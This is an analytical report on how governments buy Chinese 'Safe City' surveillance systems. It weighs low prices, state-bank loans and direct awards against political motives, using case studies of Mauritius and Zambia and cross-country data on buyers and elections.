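Cameras are also only one part of the package. If they make up a fifth of a project's cost, a 40% discount on them lowers the total by only 8%. The rest of the cost is software, networks, buildings, training and upkeep, where Chinese companies may not be cheap. In Myanmar, companies sometimes use facial recognition from local or regional providers to avoid Chinese firms' licence fees, according to Biometric Update's *Myanmar expands facial recognition ready surveillance*, which summarises reporting by Reuters.

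A buyer that has taken the full bundle is less able to do this. It may have paid very little for the cameras and then be tied to one company's licence fees for as long as it uses them. Bundles also make prices harder to compare, because the company can discount the part the buyer knows how to price and recover the money on the rest.

### State support and the companies' replies

A common explanation for low Chinese prices is that the state pays part of the cost. *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise* (Yap, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, estimated that Huawei may have received up to $75 billion in loans, tax breaks and other state support. Analysts and customers said the support helped Huawei undercut its rivals by some 30%. The 30% figure is for Huawei's business in general, which is mainly telecoms networks, not for Safe City systems.

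The actual subsidy was less than $75 billion, because about $46 billion of that was loans, credit lines and other support from state lenders, and borrowers have to repay loans. The subsidy in a loan is only the difference between its interest rate and the rate the borrower would otherwise have paid. The rest was up to $25 billion in tax savings between 2008 and 2018, about $2 billion in land discounts and $1.6 billion in grants.

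More than $30 billion of the credit was for Huawei's customers. For at least Huawei's first decade abroad, state banks lent to its customers in developing countries at about 3%, around half of China's benchmark rate. Huawei told Yap that customers had seldom used more than 10% of the $30 billion credit line from China Development Bank, a state lender. If so, they were borrowing about $3 billion at a time, and interest three percentage points below the market rate would have saved them around $90 million a year. The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the Huawei deputy chairman's 2011 statement that the bank had lent its customers $10 billion since 2004, unless they repaid very quickly.

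Huawei described its grants as "small and non-material" and said that many of the tax breaks were open to other companies. South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government 'no different'* reports that a Huawei vice-president said the company had never received "any additional or special treatment" and that foreign technology companies in China get similar support. This is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism but not to the charge of low prices, because a tax break that every technology company in China receives still helps companies that do most of their work there to undercut those that don't.

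Western companies also receive state help, but much less of it in the cases Yap compared. Cisco, Huawei's largest American competitor, received $44.5 million in grants, loans and other assistance from 2000 onwards. Swedish authorities had provided about $10 billion in export credit assistance to the country's entire technology and telecoms sector by 2018. Over five years, Huawei received 17 times as much in official grants as the Finnish company Nokia reported, while Ericsson of Sweden reported none.

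Security scanners are a closer comparison to surveillance cameras, and in December 2025 the European Union opened an in-depth investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese state-controlled company that makes them for airports, ports and borders. The European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation* (2026) lists signs of grants, tax reductions and cheap loans. According to the notice, subsidies to the Chinese parent could have let its European subsidiaries offer lower prices, which could have won them more tenders and discouraged competitors from bidding.

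These findings are preliminary and do not decide the case. Nuctech replied that it had "always operated independently" and on market terms, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes* (2025). In May 2026 the Chinese government urged people and organisations not to cooperate with the investigation, as AFP reported in *China urges non-compliance with EU probe of scanner firm Nuctech* (2026). If they refuse to cooperate, the Commission will find it harder to establish how much of Nuctech's price advantage came from the state.

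### Free cameras

A system can be free, but a gift is poor evidence of what its supplier normally charges. Huawei gave Valenciennes 240 cameras worth €2 million and three programs for analysing the pictures, according to the French data-protection authority's account in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France. Under the contract, which the city released to a campaign group, Huawei had no such system in French towns and wanted to adapt it to local conditions "with the perspective of its sale and deployment in France", as translated in Privacy International's *Huawei in Valenciennes*.

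The gift was therefore a free sample, and Huawei presumably hoped to recover the cost from later customers. American companies have done much the same. Privacy International points out that IBM gave selected cities some of its smart-city technology for free.

Free equipment might weaken safeguards even more than a discount would, because a city that accepts a gift may never compare suppliers or write down its requirements. Privacy International argues that a data-protection impact assessment should help a government choose between suppliers, but Valenciennes was still working on its assessment when the cameras were already running.

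The gift wasn't free in the long run either. Huawei ended the partnership after about four years, and without its technicians to maintain them, the cameras were going to become obsolete. The city would then have to pay to replace them or do without.

A company that gives away a surveillance system forgoes the revenue, but when the Chinese government makes the gift, it may pay the company in full. AidData's *China donates security cameras to Cameroon* reports that in 2014 China donated cameras to Cameroon, where the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram had begun to carry out attacks, and that Huawei installed them. Cameroon paid nothing, so no competitor could have won the sale by offering a discount, but Huawei may have received its full price from Beijing.

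### How police orders at home lower export prices

Chinese suppliers could be cheap abroad even without export subsidies. Facial recognition software is expensive to develop and very cheap to copy, so the average cost per sale falls sharply as sales grow. Suppose a company spends $50 million on its software and $100 on making each camera. To break even, it would have to charge $600 per camera if it sold 100,000 of them, but only $150 if it sold a million.

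If the police at home buy 900,000 of those cameras at a price that covers the whole $50 million, every foreign sale above $100 adds to the company's profit. A foreign rival that has no such orders and sells 100,000 cameras would lose money at any price below $600. The home police have in effect paid for the software, although their orders may be ordinary purchases that would not count as a subsidy under trade law.

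According to Memoori, a market research firm, China made up about 40% of world video surveillance sales, and about half of the Chinese market was public projects such as Safe City. These projects, roughly a fifth of the world market, were basically closed to foreign manufacturers. Memoori's *Do Chinese Suppliers Set the Competitive Landscape for Video Cameras?* attributes the scale of Hikvision and Dahua to the protected home market and, in Hikvision's case, to large state investments and orders. Shenzhen Sunwin, the low bidder in Kyrgyzstan, had carried out similar projects in more than 20 cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, according to its vice-president in 24.kg's *Shenzhen Sunwin ready to implement second phase of Safe City project*.

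There is good evidence that police contracts help companies to export. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) follows Chinese facial recognition companies before and after their first police contract in a place that had just had above-average unrest. Within two years, the companies produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. To check that the contracts were the cause, the paper compares them with contracts from other parts of the government in equally restless places, and uses the weather to predict where unrest would occur. Part of the benefit comes from data, since police contracts can give a company access to government video for training its software.

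The study measured whether companies exported, not what they charged, so the gain could have come from better products instead of lower prices.

Domestic orders would also lower the cost of some features more than others. The company can spread the cost of a feature that Chinese police want over a huge number of cameras. If those police never ask for a log that an outside auditor can read, the few foreign buyers who want one have to pay for nearly all of its development. Making a system accountable could therefore be quite expensive even if the standard version is very cheap.

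This advantage has probably shrunk. Security World Market reports that China's video surveillance market contracted by 4.0% in 2025, its fourth straight yearly fall, and that large government projects remained well below their peak. SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, saw its smart-city revenue fall by 58% in the first half of 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*. Companies that have already developed their software can still sell it cheaply abroad, and may be keener to do so now that they sell less at home. But they will have fewer domestic police orders to fund each new generation of software, so foreign buyers may have to pay more of the cost.

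## Loans and direct awards: how the purchases are made

Price competition can push out safeguards only if the buyer has offers to compare. Kyrgyzstan's tender committee had three bids. Other governments had one, from a company that brought a design and often a Chinese state bank willing to lend. Where those governments' systems lack safeguards, the cause must be something other than price competition.

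### Buying from a single bidder

In an open tender, a ministry publishes what it needs, opens all the bids together and picks the winner by a rule it announced beforehand. Losing companies can complain, and auditors can later compare the winning price with the others. Outsiders also see the requirements before anyone signs, so a rival bidder or a journalist could notice if the ministry has forgotten to ask for an access log.

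With an unsolicited bid, the company writes the first description of the project. The police may only have wanted clearer pictures from their existing cameras, but the company will naturally propose what it sells. This is not improper, since companies sometimes have better ideas than ministries. A careful government can publish the proposal and invite competing offers, while giving the first company the right to match the best one (a Swiss challenge). A less careful government goes straight to a direct award, a contract given to one supplier without competing bids. Procurement laws generally allow direct awards only for particular reasons, but national security is one of them, and a surveillance system easily qualifies.

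A tied loan also limits the buyer to suppliers from the lender's country. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, the state's Export-Import Bank, that the borrower has to spend on Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. Such a loan excludes Japanese and Swedish companies, but Chinese companies can still compete. In Quetta, consortia led by Huawei and ZTE bid against each other. The buyer is left with a single price only if it awards the contract directly or the lender insists on one company, as in Islamabad.

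Many of these loans are preferential buyer's credits, in which the state bank lends to the foreign customer at a subsidised rate so that the customer can pay a Chinese company. The contract can come well before the loan, as in Mauritius, where Huawei had its contract more than three months before the bank signed. By then the supplier, equipment and price were fixed, and it remained only to judge whether the credit was good value.

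### Mauritius: from an upgrade to 4,000 cameras

Democracies also buy surveillance systems this way, including Mauritius, an island country of about 1.3 million people. It has an independent auditor, a procurement law and one of the best data-protection laws in Africa, according to *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* by Roukaya Kasenally, a democracy scholar at the University of Mauritius. Kasenally drew on parliamentary records and unnamed people close to the project.

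By 2011, Dahua and a Chinese state contractor had put up 340 police cameras around Mauritius's capital, Port Louis, and the resort of Grand Baie. China's commerce ministry had financed the cameras and a police radio network with interest-free loans, according to AidData's *MOFCOM provides RMB 30 million interest-free loan for CCTV Street Surveillance System*. AidData is a research laboratory at William & Mary, an American university, that tracks Chinese lending. The pictures were too coarse for analysis software, so officers had to go through the footage by eye. Repayments on the loans run until 2027, so Mauritius was still paying for its first system when it ordered the second.

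The Mauritian police had been discussing an upgrade when Huawei submitted an unsolicited bid in 2015, an insider told Kasenally. The upgrade grew into a full Safe City package with 4,000 cameras, a command centre, a radio network and 4,500 smartphones. The public first heard of it in the July 2016 budget speech, which described it as a pilot. In December 2017 the cabinet decided that the police should contract with Mauritius Telecom, which is partly state-owned. Four days later the police signed a 20-year contract.

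The arrangement has four steps:

1. Mauritius Telecom buys the system from Huawei.
2. China Eximbank lends Mauritius Telecom $73.7 million towards the price, and the government guarantees the loan.
3. The police lease the system from Mauritius Telecom.
4. Mauritius Telecom repays the bank, presumably out of the lease payments.

The government held no tender, relying on section 3(1)(a) of the Public Procurement Act, which exempts purchases that protect national security if the Prime Minister so decides. Under the ordinary rules, losing bidders can ask why they lost and challenge the decision before an independent review panel. The exemption removed this safeguard too, because a purchase outside the Act has no losing bidders and is not subject to the panel's review.

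In June 2018 the opposition MP Osman Mahomed asked what evidence there was of a competitive approach. In an interview with L'Express, *In the Safe City project, things are being done on the sly* (2018), he pointed out that two other licensed operators might have supplied the network, and asked why the government was guaranteeing a loan to a company that always claimed to be private. His question about the loan had been first on the list for Prime Minister's Question Time, but the speaker announced that another minister would answer it if time permitted. This moved it to the end of the list, so Mahomed withdrew it and submitted a new one.

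In *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven*, Huawei claims to be the only vendor that can combine command, surveillance, transport and cloud computing, and writes that the government chose it and Mauritius Telecom together. If no other company could do the job, a tender would have been pointless. But ZTE has won contracts for whole packages in Zambia and Pakistan, and a tender would have tested Huawei's claim at little cost.

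Kasenally suggests two reasons for the choice, neither of them price. One anonymous informant believed that the government picked Mauritius Telecom because its managers were close to the small group that ran the project. Kasenally also notes that Mauritius had just gone to arbitration against Britain over the Chagos Islands, which soured its relations with Britain and the United States and made it a good moment to move closer to China.

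### What the loan was worth

AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project* gives the terms as 2% interest over 20 years, with seven years' grace, during which the borrower pays interest but none of the sum it borrowed. The grant element is the share of such a loan that amounts to a gift. It equals one minus the present value of the repayments divided by the sum lent:

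G = 1 − PV / L, where PV = Σ Rₜ / (1 + d)ᵗ

L is the sum lent, Rₜ is the repayment in year t, and d is the discount rate, roughly the interest rate the borrower would have paid elsewhere. Later payments cost less in today's money. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in 20 years is worth 15 cents now, and at 5% it is worth 38 cents.

If Mauritius Telecom pays once a year, it pays only interest for the first seven years, about $1.47 million a year. From the eighth year to the twentieth, it repays a thirteenth of the loan each year, about $5.67 million, plus interest on the balance. The payments total $94.3 million. Discounted at 10%, they are worth $31.3 million, so the grant element is 1 − 31.3/73.7, or about 58%. AidData gives 56%, apparently because its schedule has the first repayment in March 2025, at the end of the seventh year. Fourteen equal instalments starting then give 56%.

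At a 5% discount rate, the same payments are worth $52.2 million and the grant element falls to about 29%. Donors traditionally used 10% to judge aid loans, but that is high for a company with a government guarantee, and 5% is probably closer to what Mauritius Telecom would have paid. On that basis the gift was worth about $21 million, half the $42 million implied by the 10% rate.

The police pay the leases rather than repaying the loan, and the payment schedule is public because the auditors obtained it. The main lease requires a $13 million advance, then $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the next 13. Steel poles for the cameras add $9.3 million over the whole period, and a separate lease for the radio system costs about $2.3 million a year. The total is $465.3 million before tax.

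The lease payments total about six times the $73.7 million loan, but much of that money isn't due until the 2030s. Discounted at 5%, the leases cost about $290 million, or four times the loan. The two amounts also aren't directly comparable, because the loan covered only part of Huawei's contract and the leases presumably pay for the network and 20 years of upkeep as well.

The gift in the loan was therefore worth only about 7% of what the police agreed to pay. If a tender would have cut the price of the leases by more than that, Mauritius lost more by not holding one than it gained from the cheap credit. A saving of that size is plausible, though nobody can say whether it was available. In Lahore, Huawei cut its price by 25% without a rival bidder, and the same cut to the Mauritian leases would have saved about $72 million, more than three times the value of the gift. The gift also went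 first to Mauritius Telecom, so the police benefited only if the company lowered its fees accordingly.

### What the auditors could not see

The Director of Audit, who heads the National Audit Office, is as hard to dismiss as a judge, and the constitution gives him access to all records relating to the public accounts. When his staff asked the police for the leases, the police said non-disclosure clauses prevented them from sharing them, and the auditors saw only certain extracts. In their report on the 2019–20 accounts, they called the constitutionality of the clauses "questionable".

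*Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers of the Director*, by the legal columnist Lex, quotes the confidentiality clause from one of the leases. A party that receives confidential information may not pass it to anyone else without written permission from the party that supplied it. Mauritius Telecom, which the state partly owned, could therefore have given permission.

The Prime Minister told parliament that the auditors should have asked the Attorney General whether the police were right. Lex replied that the law lets the Director of Audit ask for an opinion on the meaning of an enactment, not of a contract clause, and also lets him demand information from any public officer. The police said they were seeking the Attorney General's advice themselves. But the Attorney General was a member of the government, so his opinion would have been a weak substitute for the auditor's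 own right to the information.

The secrecy also made the spending hard to trace. According to L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021), the auditors could not confirm that payments of some Rs 760 million, or about $25 million, were valid and accurate, because they did not receive the documents. Kasenally describes this as spending without vouchers, a slightly stronger claim than the auditors made. The auditors also noted that the government had appointed no consultant to manage the project.

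The Mauritian police awarded the contract for the leases directly, and they gave the auditors no evidence that anyone had assessed whether the payments were fair. This is the auditors' most important finding for the argument about price, because price competition can erode safeguards only if the buyer decides on cost.

The auditors could still find out how much of the system was working. In January 2021, about 18 months after the project was due to finish, the police had accepted cameras at 756 of 2,000 sites, and one of the seven sub-command centres was open. The causes of the delay included server problems and cameras whose serial numbers didn't match the specifications. The government seems to have held money back, since the advance and one year's fees come to about $33 million, more than it had paid by June 2020.

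The government's secrecy extended beyond Chinese cameras and predated the loan from Beijing. Lex's article mentions similar non-disclosure agreements in earlier fuel contracts. In the same audit, the Director's staff could not see 60 procurement files from the health ministry because the anti-corruption commission had taken them for an inquiry into pandemic purchases.

### Mauritius after the audit

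By 2022 ministers were blaming the project on Sherry Singh, who had run Mauritius Telecom. L'Express' *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* (2022), an introduction to a reprint of Kasenally's essay, rejected this because the Prime Minister, Pravind Jugnauth, had repeatedly defended the project in parliament as a matter of national security. The dispute shows one drawback of putting a company between the police and the supplier, which is that each party could blame another when something went wrong. Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City* calls the company only the project's "Technology Infrastructure provider", although it was also the borrower and the landlord.

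Jugnauth's party lost power in 2024. International IDEA's *Mauritius* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the new Prime Minister, Navinchandra Ramgoolam, told parliament he had halted a mass surveillance system that he alleged the previous government had set up. Concern had grown after someone leaked recordings of politicians' and journalists' phone calls, so he was apparently referring to the interception of communications, not the street cameras.

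The cameras are still in place, and part of the system has already come up for renewal. In August 2026 the politician Dev Sunassy complained to the Financial Crimes Commission about a new contract for the central software and servers. Citing a whistleblower, he alleged that two companies had bid about Rs 700 million apart and that the authorities had chosen the more expensive bid, according to Le Mauricien's *FCC*. If the 20-year leases don't cover the renewal, the system will cost more than $465.3 million. The allegation is unproven, and the more expensive bid may have been better or included safeguards that the other lacked.

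If Sunassy's account is right, though, competition was possible for the most sensitive part of the system. The state has also held an ordinary international tender for cashless bus tickets, which record people's movements too. Osman Mahomed, who asked about competition in 2018, is now the minister of land transport, and the tender drew three bids, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026). The two purchases aren't directly comparable, because bus tickets are not police equipment and the government has changed.

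### Zambia: a contract cancelled and revived

In January 2013 Zambia's Ministry of Home Affairs signed a $210 million contract with ZTE to put cameras on the streets and highways and in the bus stations of the capital, Lusaka. According to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*, a network of African parliamentarians against corruption objected that ZTE had won without going through the bidding process and that other bidders had lower costs. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a contract awarded without bidding shouldn't have other bidders. Perhaps rival companies had made offers that the ministry ignored, or perhaps it had begun a tender and not followed it.

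Critics also alleged that officials of the ruling Patriotic Front might have received kickbacks. In September 2013 the home affairs minister, Edgar Lungu, cancelled the contract and referred the case to the Anti-Corruption Commission and the Auditor General. At this point Zambia's safeguards had worked unusually well, since public pressure had stopped a surveillance contract of more than $200 million within eight months of signing.

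In April 2015, under Lungu's presidency, a deputy minister announced that the government would bring the bid back. In October 2016 China Development Bank agreed to lend $178.5 million towards a new contract with ZTE, and in 2017 the government borrowed another $78.6 million for the project from the London branch of the American bank Citibank. Construction began in December 2017 and the system was due by November 2020, but by February 2022 AidData had found no evidence that it was complete.

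The two loans total $257.1 million, 22% more than the contract Lungu had cancelled. Some of the difference may reflect a larger project or financing costs, since the price of the 2016 contract isn't public, but nothing suggests that the controversy led to a cheaper deal. The interest rate on the Chinese loan is unknown.

If there were cheaper bidders, as alleged, the ministry paid more for ZTE, and the premise that it decided on price is false. A Chinese loan could have made ZTE's offer cheaper overall, but the ministry chose ZTE more than three years before the loan. It may still have expected Chinese credit from the start. The erosion argument would also need the rival systems to have had better safeguards, and nobody has suggested that they did.

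The loan may nevertheless have undone a safeguard. Without finance, a minister loses little by giving in to protesters, because the project might never have gone ahead. With $178.5 million on offer, a minister who gives in also gives up the loan. Credit would then have weakened oversight by rewarding the government for ignoring objections, rather than by tempting it to save money. However, the deputy minister's announcement came 18 months before the loan, so the government had decided to revive the project before the money was certain.

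### The terms other governments got

Tajikistan borrowed $20.9 million from China Eximbank in 2013 for 855 Huawei cameras in its capital, Dushanbe. The bank split the sum into two loans, recorded in AidData's *China Eximbank provides $8.36 million government concessional loan for Safe City Project* and *China Eximbank provides $12.54 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project*. The government expected to repay them out of traffic fines. The system reportedly brought in $4 million in fines in less than 15 months, or more than $3 million a year, while the interest due in the grace period was under $0.4 million a year. Officials can barely notice the price of a system financed this way, because drivers' fines exceed the loan payments from the first year and the cabinet doesn't have to give up another project.

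Mongolia agreed to the loan terms before it chose what to buy. In 2015 it signed a general agreement for a $1 billion credit line, and every project under it has the same interest rate and repayment period. In one project, a $28.3 million loan paid for Dahua to install 8,000 to 10,000 cameras in Ulaanbaatar, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $28.3 million preferential buyer's credit for Surveillance Cameras*. Under this kind of agreement, adding or dropping safeguards does not change a project's interest rate.

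In Côte d'Ivoire, even the size of the loan is in doubt. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $57.1 million preferential buyer's credit for Phase 1* describes the loan for Huawei's 1,000 cameras and 270 kilometres of cable in Abidjan. But the bank had paid out 117% of the $57.1 million by March 2020, and the Ivorian government's own aid database lists a considerably larger loan. Shinn's notice of Guinea's new loan gives no terms.

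AidData's grant elements are not comparable across loans. It gives 56% for Mauritius and 41% for Mongolia, although the two loans have the same interest rate, length and grace period. The table therefore uses the method applied to Mauritius above, with yearly payments, for every loan whose terms are known. The lender was China Development Bank in Zambia and China Eximbank everywhere else.

| Borrower and year | Chinese loan | Interest, length, grace | Grant element at 10% | Grant element at 5% | Progress |
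|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan, 2013 | $8.4m | 1.5%, 20 years, 11 years | 66% | 38% | Finished October 2015 |
| Tajikistan, 2013 | $12.5m | 2%, 20 years, 9 years | 60% | 31% | Finished October 2015 |
| Mongolia, credit line of 2015 | $28.3m | 2%, 20 years, 7 years | 58% | 29% | About 20% done in 2019 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2016 | $57.1m | Unknown | – | – | Finished February 2021, 22 months late |
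| Zambia, 2016 | $178.5m | Unknown | – | – | No sign of completion by February 2022 |
| Mauritius, 2018 | $73.7m | 2%, 20 years, 7 years | 58% | 29% | Unfinished in January 2021 |
| Guinea, 2026 | $56m | Unknown | – | – | Newly signed |

The loans with known terms are cheap, and their terms are so alike that they look like standard products. But these loans total about $123 million of the roughly $415 million in the table. For the other 70%, including the largest loan, the claim that Chinese credit is cheap is inferred from the smaller loans.

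### The case for the loans

A finance minister has good arguments for these loans. If Mauritius Telecom would otherwise have paid 5%, it saved about $21 million, and a poorer country with worse credit would save more on a loan of the same size. The government also gets the cameras years before it has to repay any principal. Finance is an ordinary part of competition between exporters. The International Trade Administration, the US export promotion agency, tells companies selling to Mauritius that payment terms and financing can matter as much as price in winning government work.

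Some of the systems work. Dushanbe had its cameras running within months of the loan, and Abidjan got its network, though nearly two years late. A country that cannot borrow elsewhere might otherwise have no system.

This defence justifies the credit but not the way Mauritius bought the system. A government can take a loan at 2% without a direct award or a secret contract. It can ask several Chinese companies for prices, show the contract to its auditor, publish the lease payments and pay an engineer to check the serial numbers. These steps would cost a small part of the $21 million.

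### Whether the price or the route removed the safeguards

Kyrgyzstan bought through a tender at a very low price, and a local news agency was able to publish all three bids. Mauritius held no tender, and nobody outside the deal knows whether its price was low. In these two countries, the checks on the purchase depended on how the government bought, not on how much it paid. Two countries are a very small sample, though, and Kyrgyzstan's minister was accused of extortion during the work despite the tender.

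Saving money could explain why Mauritius did not hire a consultant, but it does not explain the other checks the government dropped. A tender usually lowers the price, and letting the auditor read the lease would have cost nothing. Dropping those checks looks more like an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The Data Protection Act also lets the Prime Minister lift its rules for reasons of national security.

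One version of the price argument survives this evidence, which is that cheap credit may have made the unusual route attractive. Mahomed complained in 2018 that the national debt was already above its legal ceiling. Because Mauritius Telecom borrowed the money and the police paid rent, the government could present a large investment as a yearly running cost. Kasenally points out that the company's status as a private business also put it beyond parliament's reach. The government would have faced harder questions if it had needed to find $74 million in one year's budget. On this account the loan did weaken oversight, but a 5% loan from a Paris bank with the same structure would have weakened it just as much.

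It is harder to say who wanted the secrecy. Kasenally writes that confidentiality clauses are common in big projects with Chinese finance, and the loan agreement in Mauritius is confidential too. Huawei also had a commercial reason to hide its prices from its next customer. But the clause that stopped the auditors was in a contract between the Mauritian police and a Mauritian company, and the exemption from the tender rules was the Prime Minister's decision. If China Eximbank had demanded both, its other borrowers should have similar clauses and exemptions, whatever their politics. If the government wanted them, its purchases from other countries should be secret too, as its fuel purchases apparently were.

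## Price or politics: what the data on buyers show

Mauritius and Zambia each bought in unusual circumstances, so neither case can settle whether the missing safeguards are due to low prices or to what the governments themselves wanted. Data on many buyers can show broader patterns. Buyers of Chinese systems should mostly be poor countries that depend on cheap credit if price is the explanation, and governments that want to control their citizens if politics is.

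### Which governments have the technology

The best-known list of buyers is the surveillance index that the political scientist Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019) describes the method. The project, which had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, searched news reports, company websites, academic articles and other public sources for each of 176 countries. They trusted major international newspapers most and national media next, and used blogs only when several other sources agreed. For each country they asked whether there was documented evidence that the government had AI surveillance technology, what type it was, and which companies supplied it.

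This method misses anything nobody has written about. The researchers left out Hungary, Belarus and Angola, among others, because the evidence there was only circumstantial. Feldstein also points out that Huawei has reasons to advertise its systems, while other companies keep theirs out of the public record.

The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) covers 179 countries and records AI surveillance technology in 97 of them.

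| Technology | Countries in 2019 | Countries in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI surveillance | 75 of 176 | 97 of 179 |
| Smart city or safe city platform | 56 | 64 |
| Public facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing (data analysis that guides police work) | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | Not counted | 38 |

The share of countries rose from 43% to 54%, but the new category and a longer search may explain some of that rise. The update stops at March 2022, and there seems to be no later edition. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page still describes the 176-country version.

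Democracies buy AI surveillance as readily as dictatorships. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, by Feldstein, counts 52 democracies among the 97 countries that have it, using ratings from the V-Dem research project. In the 2019 edition of the index, 51% of advanced democracies had the technology, compared with 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the countries in between. Feldstein concluded that military spending predicted who would buy better than regime type did, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had the technology. But the index counts equipment from every seller, so it can't be used to explain which countries choose cheap sellers.

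Between the two extremes, a discount could sway a government that cares a little about oversight. Feldstein identifies 67 "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic features, and finds surveillance AI in 44 of them (66%), compared with 53 of the other 112 countries (47%). He chose the swing states partly by his own judgement, and their greater use of surveillance may have nothing to do with price.

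The index records only whether a government has the technology. It counts France, where the law bans real-time facial recognition, the same as Uganda, where Huawei technicians helped officials spy on political opponents, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Feldstein cites. He decided not to score how governments use their systems, because so little is known that a score would mostly reflect the researcher's own bias. This was sensible, but it means the index cannot be used to check whether countries with cheaper systems have fewer safeguards.

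### Who buys from China

Beraja and colleagues built a dataset of deals, starting with the 1,300 citations in Feldstein's reading list. They used software to extract the seller, buyer and year, and research assistants checked the results, which left 313 confirmed deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the index, and added the exports of companies on a commercial list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms. This produced the 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had 250 of the deals and the United States had 215.

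Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies. The researchers classed those that scored 7 or more on the Polity scale as mature democracies and the rest as autocracies or weak democracies. The scale runs from −10 for the most autocratic countries to 10 for the most democratic.

Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 import deals each, fewer than half the 18.2 that mature democracies averaged. But they averaged more deals with Chinese companies, 2.2 compared with 1.6. Chinese companies therefore accounted for about a quarter of the deals in the less democratic group and under a tenth of those in mature democracies.

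The less democratic countries might simply trade more with China in everything. To allow for this, the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, using 16 headings from United Nations trade statistics. In simplified form, their equation for Chinese exports is

trade = β₀ + β₁A + β₂S + β₃(A × S) + controls

Trade is 1 if China sold a technology to a country and 0 if it didn't. A is 1 if the country is an autocracy or weak democracy, and S is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. β₁ captures any general Chinese tendency to sell to less democratic countries, and β₂ captures any general difference between surveillance AI and the other goods. β₃ is the remaining extra likelihood that China sells surveillance AI in particular to less democratic countries. The controls include the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from China.

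Chinese surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to reach an autocracy or weak democracy than a mature democracy of similar economic size and distance. This estimate (β₃ = 0.222) has a standard error of 0.103, which gives a plausible range of about 2 to 42 points. The standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance, and researchers usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error, as this one is. China's exports of the other technologies showed no such difference. For American surveillance AI the estimate was close to zero, at −0.015 with a standard error of 0.077.

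China's deals split almost evenly between more and less democratic countries. That is still a tilt toward the less democratic ones, because they are poorer, and poorer countries usually buy less.

The finding mostly holds up in other versions of the test. Microsoft, IBM and Google have restricted their own exports, starting with Microsoft in 2018. In a check limited to deals up to 2017, the Chinese estimate fell to 0.166 (standard error 0.099), and American exports leaned clearly towards mature democracies. The paper reports the same Chinese figures for a separate check that uses only Feldstein's sources, so one set is probably a copying error. A later version may correct it, since Kao (2025), one of the four researchers, lists the paper in his CV as invited for resubmission to the *American Economic Review*.

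Aid provides the most useful test of the argument about price. If cheap Chinese money attracted buyers, the countries that received more of it should have bought more Chinese surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues found no sign of this. One standard deviation more Chinese aid, a sizeable difference, was associated with an increase of only 0.4 points in the likelihood of buying, and the tilt towards less democratic countries stayed at 22 points.

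This is weaker evidence against a price effect than it looks. The standard error was 4.9 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 9-point fall to a 10-point rise. The researchers also counted all Chinese aid to a country, whatever its purpose, while a tied loan like the one in Mauritius pays for one particular system. When they counted only direct financing, the estimate rose to 3.6 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

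The researchers suggest that less democratic governments may prefer Chinese systems for their price or for features such as the ability to suppress unrest. Beijing may also be subsidising sales to these governments, but the researchers say they can't test this with their data.

### Unrest and elections

The timing of purchases is a clue to what governments want. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports worldwide. When an autocracy or weak democracy had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, it was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Its imports didn't clearly rise beforehand, and there was no lasting rise afterwards. Mature democracies didn't react this way. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to surveillance AI, but imports of other advanced technologies didn't.

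Price is a poor explanation for why governments buy surveillance AI in years of unrest, because a Chinese company has no obvious reason to cut its prices when a customer has riots. If Beijing were offering better terms to friendly governments in trouble, its other spending there would probably rise too, but researchers found no change in Chinese investment and construction in those years. The governments more likely wanted more control. Some may also have wanted cameras for ordinary public order, which would not conflict with accepting an auditor.

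The researchers then compared elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies in 2005–07 with those in the last years of the data. They used an index of election quality that covers questions such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether there was violence. Elections got worse in countries that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. One standard deviation more imports was associated with a decline of 0.53 to 0.70, about as large as the typical gap between two such countries.

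The researchers suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control." A ruler who has decided to hold on to power may buy cameras, harass the opposition and keep out election monitors, all for the same reason. The pattern would also fit the idea that cameras help governments undermine elections, but the researchers don't claim that.

The estimates for American exports also support this reading, but they are less precise. The table shows the estimates for both countries from the versions with the fewest controls, and standard errors are in brackets.

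| Estimate for autocracies and weak democracies | Chinese surveillance AI | American surveillance AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra likelihood of buying, compared with mature democracies | 0.222 (0.103) | −0.015 (0.077) |
| Change in imports in a year of high unrest | 0.073 (0.041) | 0.110 (0.152) |
| Change in quality of elections, with more imports during unrest | −0.556 (0.209) | −0.671 (0.360) |

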